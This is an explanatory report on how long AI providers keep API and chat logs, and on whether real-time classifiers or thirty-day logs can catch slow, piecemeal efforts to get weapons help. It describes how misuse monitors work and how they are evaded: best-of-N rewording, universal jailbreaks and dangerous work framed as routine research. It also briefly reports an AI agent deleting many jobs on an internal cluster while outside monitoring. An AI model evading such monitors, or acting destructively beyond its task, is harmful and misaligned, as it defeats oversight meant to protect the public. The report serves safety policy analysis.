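# How long AI providers must keep logs to catch slow weapons-related misuse

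## What AI providers log and how long they keep it

Companies that offer AI models over the internet usually keep a temporary copy of what their customers send and what the models return, partly to catch people who use the models to do harm. Businesses and developers mostly reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to it. Providers commonly delete their copies of API traffic after about thirty days. An attempt to obtain a weapon can take much longer. If someone spends six months on it and asks a model for help along the way, the provider will have deleted about five months of the requests by the end.

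Suppose someone sends one relevant request a week for 26 weeks. A provider that deletes logs after thirty days never holds more than five of those requests at once. If the police call with a name three weeks after the last request, the provider still has two of them, and if they call after five weeks, it has none.

The *retention period* is how long a provider keeps a prompt and its answer before deleting them. The *observation window* is the stretch of past activity that a detector can read together. The window cannot be longer than the retention period of whatever the detector reads, but it can be much shorter. For example, a provider could store a year of traffic and still run a detector that reads one request at a time. The stored traffic would then not help catch misuse until someone searched it.

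An *acquisition effort* is an attempt to obtain a weapon, from first inquiries to possession, abandonment or arrest. A *trace* is one logged request that bears on such an effort, though it often won't look suspicious on its own. *Slow misuse* is harmful use spread over weeks or months, in which individual requests may look ordinary. *Coverage* is the share of acquisition efforts, or of one effort's traces, still available to a detector or investigator under a given retention period. In the made-up case, coverage is at best 5 of 26 traces, or 19 percent.

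An *abuse-monitoring log* contains the prompts, answers and related data that a provider stores to find misuse. OpenAI's log includes both the text and data computed from it, such as classifier outputs. A *classifier* is an automated system that scores a prompt or answer for signs of a given harm and may block or flag it. *Flagged content* is anything a classifier or human reviewer has marked as a possible violation. Classifier scores are one example of a *derived signal*, a record that a provider computes from the text and can keep after deleting the text. Under *zero data retention* (ZDR), the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers after processing the request, with limited exceptions.

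### What stored logs are for

A provider can use old traffic to link requests made at different times, to review past activity after a tip, or to rescan it with a better classifier. Policies rarely distinguish between these uses, although deleting the text limits each one in a different way.

Linking means reading one user's requests together to find patterns that no single request shows. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. It adds that espionage and data extortion campaigns surface only when the company's classifiers can look across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes a similar point and concedes that the company's existing safety systems compatible with zero data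 retention evaluate each interaction individually. Both companies are surely right that some misuse shows up only across many requests. But hundreds of near-identical prompts come in a burst, which a thirty-day log can capture in full, so the jailbreaking example is weak evidence about what such a log does for an effort that lasts six months.

To link requests, a provider must also know which ones came from the same user. A company that builds an app on someone else's model may send many users' requests through a single API key, so they look like one customer to the model provider. In *Security*, a help page for the xAI API and its Grok models, SpaceXSI asks such companies to attach a stable, opaque label for each end user, so that it can attribute a violation to that user rather than to the whole key. Without these labels, keeping logs longer may only give the provider more requests that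 it can't separate by user.

*Lookback* is a search of stored logs after a tip, an arrest or the discovery of a failed safeguard. It does not require any detector to have worked at the time. SpaceXSI describes its own log in roughly these terms, as a store of all API requests and responses for audits when abuse is suspected. The delay between the request and the suspicion matters most for lookback. If the tip comes two months after the last request, a thirty-day log will contain none of the requests, whether the effort lasted a week or a year. The retention period mostly affects requests that nobody flagged, because providers often keep flagged ones longer.

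A provider can rescan old traffic without first having a suspect. A provider that builds a better classifier in September could run it over traffic from the previous spring, if it still had that traffic, and find what the old classifier missed. Some providers already scan stored traffic. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it stores some traffic for "automated offline abuse detection", which means scanning the stored copy rather than the live request. Google and the companies whose models it hosts also run safety classifiers over logged data for some models. Neither AWS nor Google mentions rescanning old traffic with a newer classifier. With thirty days of text, they could do so only for the past month.

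Providers can rescan old prompts with a new classifier only if they kept the original text, since the classifier can't run on an old score. Linking activity over time can sometimes be done with scores alone, because a long run of middling scores on one account is a pattern even after the prompts are gone.

### Current retention periods

The companies that make the models keep API data for about 30 days. OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs by default for all API use and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. Anthropic automatically deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, unless the customer uses a service with longer storage under the customer's control, the two have agreed otherwise, or Anthropic needs the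 text to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. Mistral AI keeps data for 30 rolling days after the model produces its answer to monitor abuse, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2025). SpaceXSI also deletes API data after 30 days.

Most of these figures are upper limits, since "up to 30 days" and "within 30 days" both allow a company to delete sooner. Anthropic says in its developer documentation, *API and data retention*, that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for models it designates as needing thirty days of storage. One of its help pages instead describes automatic deletion within thirty days. The two statements seem to conflict, although they could both be true if deletion usually happens early. A reader cannot tell from these pages how much ordinary traffic to an older Claude model is still stored on day twenty, so any coverage figure that assumes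 a full thirty days is a best case.

Cloud platforms that host other companies' models have more complicated rules, which depend on the model and sometimes on the contract. For most of its own models, Google may log a customer's prompts only when its classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation, and it keeps those prompts for up to 90 days. This log covers far less than a 30-day log of all requests, because it omits requests that looked ordinary and, by default, exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement. For outside models that it designates "Advanced AI", a list that includes Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and several OpenAI families, Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days. For what it calls Google Frontier Models, currently only a permissive version of Gemini 4 Argon for cybersecurity work, Google may log prompts and responses for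 up to 30 days inside the customer's own environment.

On Bedrock, its service for hosted models, AWS keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days. It keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for the same period because of a rule Anthropic introduced in June 2026 for its strongest models. Some large customers have zero data retention (ZDR) for those Claude models until the end of 2026. For other models, AWS does not list any text stored for abuse detection. AWS does not share stored traffic with the companies that made the models, so they may never see it.

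Microsoft's retention period is the least clear. When its systems detect indicators of abuse on its Foundry platform, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. AI models do the first review without storing the text, and human reviewers work from a separate data store. Microsoft doesn't say how many days it keeps data in that store. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Simon (2025) pointed out that an archived version of the documentation from September 2024 had promised storage of all prompts and generated content for up to thirty days, and that the sentence had since disappeared. A Microsoft employee replied that thirty days still applied. A forum answer from February 2025 is weak evidence for a current figure, and the later documentation refers to a sample rather than all prompts and generated content.

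The consumer apps follow different rules. The table's entries for them come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Every row gives the company's published terms as of early December 2026, along with the page's own date if it has one.

| Service | Ordinary prompts and answers | Flagged or reviewed content | Date on page |
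|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days by default | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | None |
| Anthropic API | Deletion within 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years | None |
| Mistral AI API | 30 rolling days | No separate period | November 28, 2025 |
| xAI API (SpaceXSI) | 30 days | No separate period | October 10, 2026 |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | No abuse log | Suspicious prompts up to 90 days | None |
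| Google Cloud, outside "Advanced AI" models | Up to 30 days | No separate period | None |
| AWS Bedrock, OpenAI models except the gpt-oss family | No abuse log | Up to 30 days | None |
| AWS Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Up to 30 days | Same period, with possible human review | None |
| Microsoft Foundry | No storage for automated review | A sample for human review, no period given | October 3, 2025 |
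| Claude consumer apps (Anthropic) | Deletion within 30 days after the user deletes a chat; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years | None |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal obligations | None |
| Gemini apps (Google) | 18 months by default; 72 hours for temporary chats or with activity saving off | Human-reviewed chats up to 3 years | May 5, 2026 |

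### Why "thirty days" misleads

As a summary of the industry, thirty days is too short for some traffic and too long for other traffic.

Saved consumer chats are the clearest example of longer storage. OpenAI keeps regular ChatGPT conversations, including archived ones, until the user deletes them or a workspace policy removes them. Mistral AI does the same for its assistant, Le Chat. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. So someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a weapon for six months and never clears the history may leave a complete record. The thirty-day figure applies here only to the time the company takes to purge data from its systems after the user deletes it. But these companies keep the chats mainly as a service to users, who control how long most of them last, so investigators cannot count on the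 chats being available.

Something similar is true of API features that store work in progress. OpenAI distinguishes abuse-monitoring logs from "application state", the data a feature needs in order to function. For stored conversations, it keeps both kinds of data until the customer deletes them. Mistral AI keeps the inputs and outputs of its Agents API until the customer closes the account, and Anthropic's Managed Agents keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. AI agents carry out long tasks over many steps, which makes them plausible tools for a drawn-out project, and these agent products happen to keep records for longer.

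Anthropic keeps flagged content longer, storing the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and its classification scores for up to seven. That would comfortably cover most six-month efforts if a classifier flagged something, but slow misuse may not trigger one. If a classifier flags one request in week 20, Anthropic can keep that chat for two years, but it will already have deleted the API requests from weeks 1 to 15. The seven-year rule for scores also seems to have narrowed. In a superseded help page, Anthropic promised to keep classification scores for seven years for all products, whereas it now does so only if its systems have flagged the chat.

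Other long retention periods apply to data that is no longer linked to a user. Google keeps human-reviewed Gemini chats for three years, but service providers receive them disconnected from the user's account. Anthropic may keep training data for five years, but in de-identified form. Such data might help a company learn what a dangerous conversation looks like, but it is nearly useless for linking one person's requests or searching past logs for a named person.

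Zero data retention (ZDR) cuts a customer's retention period to, in effect, zero, so the provider can observe the text only during a single request. Providers grant it on different terms. OpenAI requires prior approval and makes the customer responsible for its own users' compliance. It also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customer text out of the abuse logs but leaves features that rely on stored data working. Anthropic directs customers to its sales team. Microsoft lets only customers with a Microsoft account team, or in an eligible program, apply to modify abuse monitoring, and says that some advanced models may have stricter criteria. SpaceXSI lets team administrators turn on ZDR themselves where the option is available, but advises most of them against it, partly because the company can never recover or produce the deleted content. This also makes it impossible to review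 that content later for misuse. Mistral AI's *Zero data retention* explains that ZDR is separate from opting out of training. A company can promise never to train on a prompt and still store it for a month.

Zero data retention (ZDR) has important exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years even under ZDR, and it also retains the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, even under ZDR, and reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It has also begun to offer automated monitoring that relies on storage the customer controls. The only data that ZDR is certain to remove is unflagged text, which would contain most traces of slow misuse.

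### Where the thirty-day default came from

In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* announced developer access to the model behind ChatGPT and a default thirty-day retention policy for API customers, with stricter options depending on their needs. The policy was one of several changes OpenAI made after six months of customer feedback. OpenAI also stopped using API data for training unless customers opted in and, citing better automated monitoring, stopped reviewing applications before launch. Gizmodo (2023) quoted a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that called the retention policy new and said the company was open to less than thirty days case by case. The stated purpose of keeping the data was to identify abuse and misuse.

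That explains why OpenAI adopted the policy, but not why it chose thirty days. No published derivation of that figure has come to light, from OpenAI or anyone else, and nothing in the announcement ties it to how long misuse takes to develop or be detected. The items listed alongside the policy suggest that it was a concession to customers who wanted their data deleted sooner, with enough time left for routine abuse checks. This is an inference, and OpenAI may have had better reasons that it did not publish.

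Other providers also settled on about 30 days. Open Terms Archive's *Mistral AI retains API prompts and outputs for 30 days* (2024) dates Mistral's change to May 2024. Anthropic's stated figure has varied. The superseded help page gave 28 days for business products and 90 days for backend copies from consumer products, while *Data input controls and audit*, another older Anthropic statement, gave 30 days for business products. It seems unlikely that anyone chose between 28 and 30 days by studying how people misuse models. A month is a round number, and a provider that kept logs much longer than its rivals would have had to explain why to its customers.

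### Models that leave no provider log

All of this concerns models that a company hosts. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model privately. The developer then never receives the prompts, so no retention period, however long, would preserve them. Mistral AI lists two items that it collects from people who download its models from the sharing site Hugging Face, a username and an email address, which it uses to enforce its license and to send news of new models. If another company hosts the downloaded model as a service, that company may keep its own logs.

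## The view that each request can be judged as it arrives

One view is that a provider should check each request as it arrives, block the dangerous ones and store nothing. No large provider works this way for all its customers, but a provider that grants zero data retention (ZDR) relies on this view for all the text it deletes.

### The case for storing nothing

Providers need checks that can block a request before the user sees an answer, because a log cannot withhold help that the model has already given. Logs are still useful against an effort that lasts months, because they can lead to a ban or an arrest before the person finishes.

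The view also assumes that a serious effort to build a weapon must at some point involve a recognisably dangerous request. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Each query gives the provider another chance to block the attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the Sol, Terra and Luna models, contains similar reasoning. OpenAI worries less about a single answer slipping past one safeguard, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, which frequent refusals or bans would disrupt. If that is right, slow efforts are easier to stop than quick ones. Anthropic admits it isn't sure, since someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without asking again.

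The last argument for this view is that nobody can steal, leak or seize data from a provider that has not kept it. But the customer may keep its own copy, which a thief or a court could obtain instead.

Anthropic moved some way toward this view in early 2026. In 2025 it had planned to scan stored traffic for biological and chemical misuse as well as blocking it in real time, because a classifier may perform better when it has more time to run. By February 2026 Anthropic had put less emphasis on the scans because their results were not actionable enough to prioritise. This supports the view, but the company had wanted the scans mainly to find new ways around its safeguards, not to piece together one person's project. In June 2026 it began requiring thirty days of storage for its strongest models.

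### How a real-time classifier works

A real-time classifier is usually a smaller AI system that runs alongside the main model and scores the prompt, the answer or both. If a score is above the provider's threshold, the system blocks the request or answer, or sends the request to a weaker model. Checking the prompt can stop a request before the main model starts, while checking the answer can cut the answer off partway through.

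OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 has two main stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which threat category, if any, the answer falls under and blocks answers in the high-risk categories. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. If these classifiers predict harmful output, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check clears it.

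Judging each request as it arrives doesn't require the provider to store anything afterward. An API request often includes the earlier turns of its conversation, so a classifier that stores nothing may still read the whole conversation. But if the user starts a new conversation the next day, the classifier has no access to the old one.

Lowering a classifier's threshold for blocking requests lets fewer dangerous ones through but blocks more innocent ones. Because almost all traffic is innocent, even a very low rate of mistaken blocks produces many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that ten requests in a million are dangerous and that the classifier blocks 0.1 percent of innocent ones. It would then block about 1,000 innocent requests and at most ten dangerous ones. A single block is therefore poor evidence that someone is planning an attack. When Anthropic tried a classifier for nuclear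 weapons on real traffic, it flagged some conversations that the company later judged benign, including some prompted by events in the Middle East.

### Measured performance

Classifiers now need much less computing power than they once did, and in testing they have added few refusals for ordinary users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an earlier version of Anthropic's system on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from the company's consumer app. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

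*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) set each system's threshold so that it refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It then compared how often attacks succeeded, using exchanges in which human testers had sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's activations, almost matched a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining probes with the separate classifier could beat that classifier alone with a hundredth of the computation, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes. That is little enough computation for a provider to check every request. But the testers were trying to get plainly dangerous answers, so we can't learn much from the results about a person who asks only ordinary-looking questions.

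In biology, OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 had a recall, the share of dangerous cases caught, of 87.7 percent for prompts, 89.7 percent for answers and 94.8 percent overall. OpenAI built the test from borderline cases in real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. The test was meant to be hard, so recall on blatant requests may be higher. But the real examples of misuse include only those that somebody had already noticed. OpenAI does not give a false-positive rate, which makes its figures hard to compare with Anthropic's. The figures are also relevant to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which use the same safeguards.

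SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, got a less favourable result when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol with benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99 percent of the safe prompts but refused only 66 percent of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. SecureBio ran this test after the limited release, apparently with OpenAI's filters on, whereas it had tested the model's capabilities with them off. The two organisations may also define "high-risk" differently. Even so, the gap between 66 and 94.8 percent is a good reason not to treat any single figure as the chance of catching a real attacker.

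If the higher figure applied to every attempt, and each attempt were independent, someone who kept rewording a dangerous request would get about 18 blocks for every success. The provider could easily notice this pattern if it kept count, but with no stored records it would treat the nineteenth attempt like the first. The argument that one request will give the effort away is therefore much stronger if the provider keeps at least a record of its blocks, as Anthropic does even under ZDR.

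In practice, attempts are not independent. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting past safeguards that works on many different requests, so a person who has one may never be blocked. Anthropic had expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available for at most one day in five to ten. As of February 2026 it knew of none since May 2025, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix those that testers reported privately. But in October 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated testing system had matched or beaten the best human attack on its biological-weapons classifiers in all 24 comparisons. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers had more access than a real attacker would, but OpenAI uses the same basic monitor design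 for biology.

Classifiers also work only on traffic that passes through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in coverage.

### What zero data retention promises and who wants it

ZDR is the closest thing on sale to this view. Besides not storing the customer's text, OpenAI promises that its staff cannot review it.

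The promise does not cover stored conversations, agents, uploaded files or batch jobs, and OpenAI may keep their data even when a customer has ZDR turned on. Some temporary copies also remain. The answer from a background job stays on disk for about ten minutes, and encrypted data that speeds up repeated prompts can stay on the machine for up to 24 hours.

OpenAI's right to withdraw ZDR for particular customers and models matters more. Under Safety Retention, it may then keep whatever its classifiers flag and have people review it. Alternatively, it can keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that people review only if the law requires it.

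Customers ask for ZDR because their prompts can contain sensitive data, such as the financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research that OpenAI lists. Without ZDR, a bank that asks a model to review loan files, or a hospital that asks it to summarise patient notes, would leave a copy with another company for a month. OpenAI says this can conflict with customers' security obligations and their commitments to the people they serve. Law firms are not on its list, but they have the same reason to ask because they owe their clients confidentiality. Some of the demand comes from OpenAI's own rules, since a customer that wants its data stored outside the United States generally has to get approval for ZDR or a similar control first.

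Many of these customers might accept storage if they controlled it. OpenAI already allows customers with a signed healthcare agreement to process patient data under both arrangements that replace ZDR. Anthropic is building a system that keeps data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* offers eligible customers ZDR until that system is ready. Anthropic therefore seems to treat ZDR as a stopgap for its strongest models.

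### Requests that never cross the threshold

The main objection is that a dangerous project can consist of individually acceptable requests. Many requests in biology are dual-use, meaning they could serve a good or a harmful purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. It also warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

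In the earlier made-up example, one effort is spread over 26 weekly requests. If a classifier blocks only requests that score above 80 out of 100, and each of these scores 40, all 26 get through. A person reading them together might be alarmed, but no one can do that if the provider hasn't stored them.

The two leading labs seem to disagree about how much this matters. In February, Anthropic judged that asking about seemingly benign topics was unlikely to help an attacker much, because it had designed its classifiers to limit such tactics. It published no measurements to support this. OpenAI holds that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several interactions together. Neither position settles the question for weapons, though Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

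This view depends on whether the most useful answers are also the easiest to recognise. Someone who gets only textbook material from a model gains little over using a library. If the useful help is specific advice about a particular dangerous project, a classifier could catch it. The view fails if a person can get that advice in a form that looks like routine lab work. It also fails if the model helps mainly with planning, purchasing or logistics, which a biology classifier may not cover at all.

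Defenders of the view can reply that providers could make their classifiers stricter. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests and rerouted them to a less capable model, which frustrated people with ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened the classifier, which cut the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85 percent in its tests. Fable 5 still rerouted dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. OpenAI's results suggest a similar trade-off in what models refuse before any monitor intervenes. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongful refusals on OpenAI's benign biology test fell from 8.3 to 1.1 percent, while safe responses to the most severe prompts fell from 95.8 to 94.3 percent.

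Another reply is to give sensitive biology help only to people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends this for specialised biology software, with stricter checks for riskier tools. AI labs do something similar with general models. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards cause high friction for some researchers, and offers vetted institutions a less restricted service. Researchers can apply for fuller access to Anthropic's models through a verification program, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In February 2026, one life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users from Anthropic's classifiers, and a few hundred other users had exemptions, not counting government customers with security clearances.

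Verification would make it much harder for a stranger to collect dual-use answers one at a time, but it would not stop a vetted scientist with bad intentions or someone who stole a vetted scientist's access key. Anthropic relies partly on continued monitoring of its trusted customers to address this risk, and OpenAI also continues to monitor its trusted users. Verification therefore weakens the case for logging everyone but strengthens the case for logging the people with the most access.

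### Evidence that would refute the view

The clearest refutation of this view would be a confirmed weapons effort in which a model gave substantial help but no single request would have triggered a good classifier. A provider that stores nothing would have no record of such a case, so the evidence would have to come from a seized device, a saved consumer chat or a provider that does keep logs. The absence of known cases among ZDR customers is therefore very weak evidence for the view.

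Researchers could test this view with a controlled trial instead of waiting for a real attack. Volunteers would work on a safe stand-in for a weapons project for several months, some with a fully safeguarded model and some with only the internet. If the group with the model did much better while triggering few or no blocks, the view would be wrong. Anthropic's published trial of whether a model helps people plan a biological weapon does not test this view, because Anthropic removed the safeguards and gave participants only two days.

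Providers that already keep logs could run an easier test by taking every confirmed weapons case in their records, hiding the outcome, and running their current classifier on each request separately. If it flagged at least one early request in nearly every case, that would support the view that each request can be judged as it arrives, at least for the kinds of misuse that providers already know how to find. If many cases were found only after someone linked several requests, the provider would have needed a log to catch them.

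## The view that a month of logs is needed

Anthropic has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time, although they were cyberattacks and not weapons efforts. The attackers used a customer's compromised account or API key against that customer's own systems, data or employees, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's second risk report. Anthropic now holds that a provider of very capable models must store all traffic for a while, including traffic from customers who would rather it stored nothing, and it has settled on thirty days. It has made a good case for storing traffic but has given almost no reason for choosing thirty days.

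### What the rule requires

The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to anyone, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic required thirty days of storage for all traffic to both models and to any later model of similar or greater capability, including traffic through other companies' clouds. Anthropic suspended both models within days and later restored them with the rule still in place.

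Most customers did not have to change anything, because Anthropic already stored their traffic. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to turn storage on before they could use the new models. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, pointed out that this overrode agreements customers had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. Customers could still confine the storage to one workspace and keep ZDR in the others, and every other Claude model remained available with ZDR.

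Data stored on Amazon's and Google's clouds remains with those companies, so someone who split a project between an AWS account and a direct Anthropic account would leave part of it in each company's logs. Anthropic does not explain whether its systems could link the two.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something, and each access is recorded in a tamper-proof log. Eligible customers can also manage their own encryption keys and get logs of who has viewed their data. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data or use it for anything but safety. It deletes the data after thirty days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

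Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under the rule: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the 5.1 versions added on August 31, and the 5.2 versions added on November 9. In it, Anthropic promises to keep prompts and answers for "at least 30 days", but GitHub (2026), which offers Claude models in its Copilot coding assistant, told customers that Anthropic would keep them for up to 30 days. If the "at least" wording is right, anyone who relies on the logs is guaranteed 30 days of them for the covered models, but not for older Claude models.

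### Reasons for linking requests

Anthropic wanted stored traffic to help it catch repeated rewordings, espionage and extortion. It also wanted to find new jailbreaks and identify innocent requests that its classifiers were blocking by mistake. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* added to this list the theft of business customers' credentials and misuse involving many tasks across several sessions and accounts.

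Stolen credentials are the best of these reasons, because the rule extended logging only to organisations that had arranged ZDR, most of them presumably established businesses. A criminal who opens an ordinary account never had ZDR. The people likely to misuse these organisations' access are thieves with a stolen key, dishonest employees, and users of products the organisations have built on the model. A thief's requests may each look harmless but be very different from what the customer normally sends, and the provider can detect this only if it has some record of normal use. The corresponding worry for weapons is a scientist at a company with ZDR, whose ordinary work provides cover.

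Anthropic called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" in the August risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. OpenAI agrees that attacks can span multiple requests. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

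Anthropic applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is, it says the requests involved in developing one may look harmless individually and become recognisable only when viewed together. This is at least a change of emphasis from February, when Anthropic doubted that seemingly benign questions would help an attacker much. But the cases Anthropic says it caught this way involved compromised accounts and keys, and the blogger mentions no weapons case.

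The risk report also describes an accidental test of how useful stored text is. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its contractors' traffic without the classifiers that block biological misuse. During that time, about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges, and the setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic could still look for misuse afterward because it had kept transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to classify them. The model flagged 62, not counting deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those. With a thirty-day log, Anthropic could have searched only about one of the eleven months. The episode supports keeping text but gives little support for deleting it after a month.

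In another incident, an AI agent working for an Anthropic employee, outside the company's monitoring, deleted a large number of jobs on an internal computing cluster. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this because it has no record of the agent's activity.

The rule doesn't cover the models on which Anthropic has found misuse, which weakens the case for it. In the cyber operations that Anthropic reported for December 2025 to August 2026, attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, all of which remain available with ZDR. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which it credits to their safeguards. The rule may also have helped, but Fable had been out for less than three months, so the record is short. Anthropic chose which models to cover based on their capability. That makes sense if a single successful attack with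 a stronger model would do much more damage, but it doesn't address the misuse already found on other models.

### From some retention to thirty days

An attacker who automates hundreds of rewordings could finish in hours. A stolen key works until the customer notices, which might take days or weeks. Extortionists usually want quick payment, while spies may stay in a network for months. These are rough guesses, since Anthropic's explanations of the rule give no durations. But when discussing the company's plans in August, Sholto Douglas, a member of its technical staff, wrote that unusual activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour", according to the technology news site The Stack.

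Long cyber campaigns may still be easy to spot in a month of logs because they can involve many requests. Suppose an intruder sends fifty requests a day for three months. Any thirty-day log from that period will contain about 1,500 of them, so a detector that misses the campaign for the first two months can still catch it in the third. Someone who sends one request a week leaves only four or five in a month of logs, which may be too few to form a pattern.

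Anthropic's estimate for a biological weapon, dozens of queries over weeks or months, could fit either case. Suppose, again for illustration, that a person sends 36 relevant queries, evenly spaced. A thirty-day log would hold about 26 of them if they were sent over six weeks, but only about six if they were sent over six months. A month is therefore ample if people use a model intensively for one short period, but probably too short if they return to it occasionally as problems come up.

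Over six months, a detector that runs every day can check overlapping thirty-day stretches of logs, and if any stretch contains an alarming combination of requests, Anthropic can flag that text and keep it longer. But the detector can't connect an unflagged question from February with one from May. How much this matters depends on whether the revealing requests come close together, which is an open question.

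Some dangerous help might leave no pattern to detect. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a review of the company's risk report, agrees with Anthropic that sustained use of a model probably raises biological risk more than a single exchange does. But it argues that one exchange could still help a great deal if it removed the only obstacle in someone's way. Keeping logs longer would not help a detector link that request to others, so the provider would have to block it on arrival or find it later through a tip.

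If Anthropic's detectors mostly analyze hours or days of activity together, the rest of the month's logs are useful mainly for searching back after an attack is discovered. This suggests a better argument for thirty days than the ones Anthropic has given. A company might learn of a new jailbreak or a stolen key two weeks after the first attack, and a month of logs would often be enough to trace what else the attacker had done. A month is much less likely to be enough for a weapons effort, because the tip may come from an arrest long after the last request.

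### Why thirty

Anthropic does not appear to have published a reason for choosing thirty days. It argues that detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time", which could mean a week or a year. Help Net Security also says, in its article *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, that the company did not argue for thirty days specifically.

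A white paper in Anthropic's Trust Center, where the company publishes security documents, is the most likely place to find a justification. Anthropic referred readers to it in an earlier version of its help page for "the threat model for retained data and associated privacy controls". That sounds more like an account of how stored data might leak than of how long attacks last. Forrester described the paper to its clients, mentioning use cases, safeguards and when Anthropic keeps data for longer, but did not mention a reason for choosing thirty days. The current help page no longer mentions the paper.

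Forrester also noted that the thirty-day period "lines up with" a White House executive order, which set up a voluntary system for AI companies to share their strongest models with the government before release. Forrester doesn't claim that the order explains the rule. The match is probably a coincidence, because access to an unreleased model has little to do with how long a company should keep its customers' prompts.

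A better explanation is that thirty days was already the usual limit for API traffic, so Anthropic could end an exemption without choosing a new period. If so, the number comes from OpenAI's 2023 default.

Anthropic could test the one-month figure against its own records. For each case it caught by linking requests, it could publish the time between the first and last relevant requests. If nearly all of these gaps were under ten days, a month would be more than enough. If many were close to thirty, the one-month limit would probably be cutting longer cases short. But the study would undercount slow misuse, because a company that deletes unflagged text after a month can't find patterns that take longer to appear. Finding no long cases would therefore be no reason to think they don't happen.

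### How customers responded

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not adopt it. Customers quickly objected. On June 10, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 over concerns about customer data and confidential information while its lawyers studied the rule. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, left Fable 5 off by default for business customers and told their administrators that turning it on meant accepting the storage of logs.

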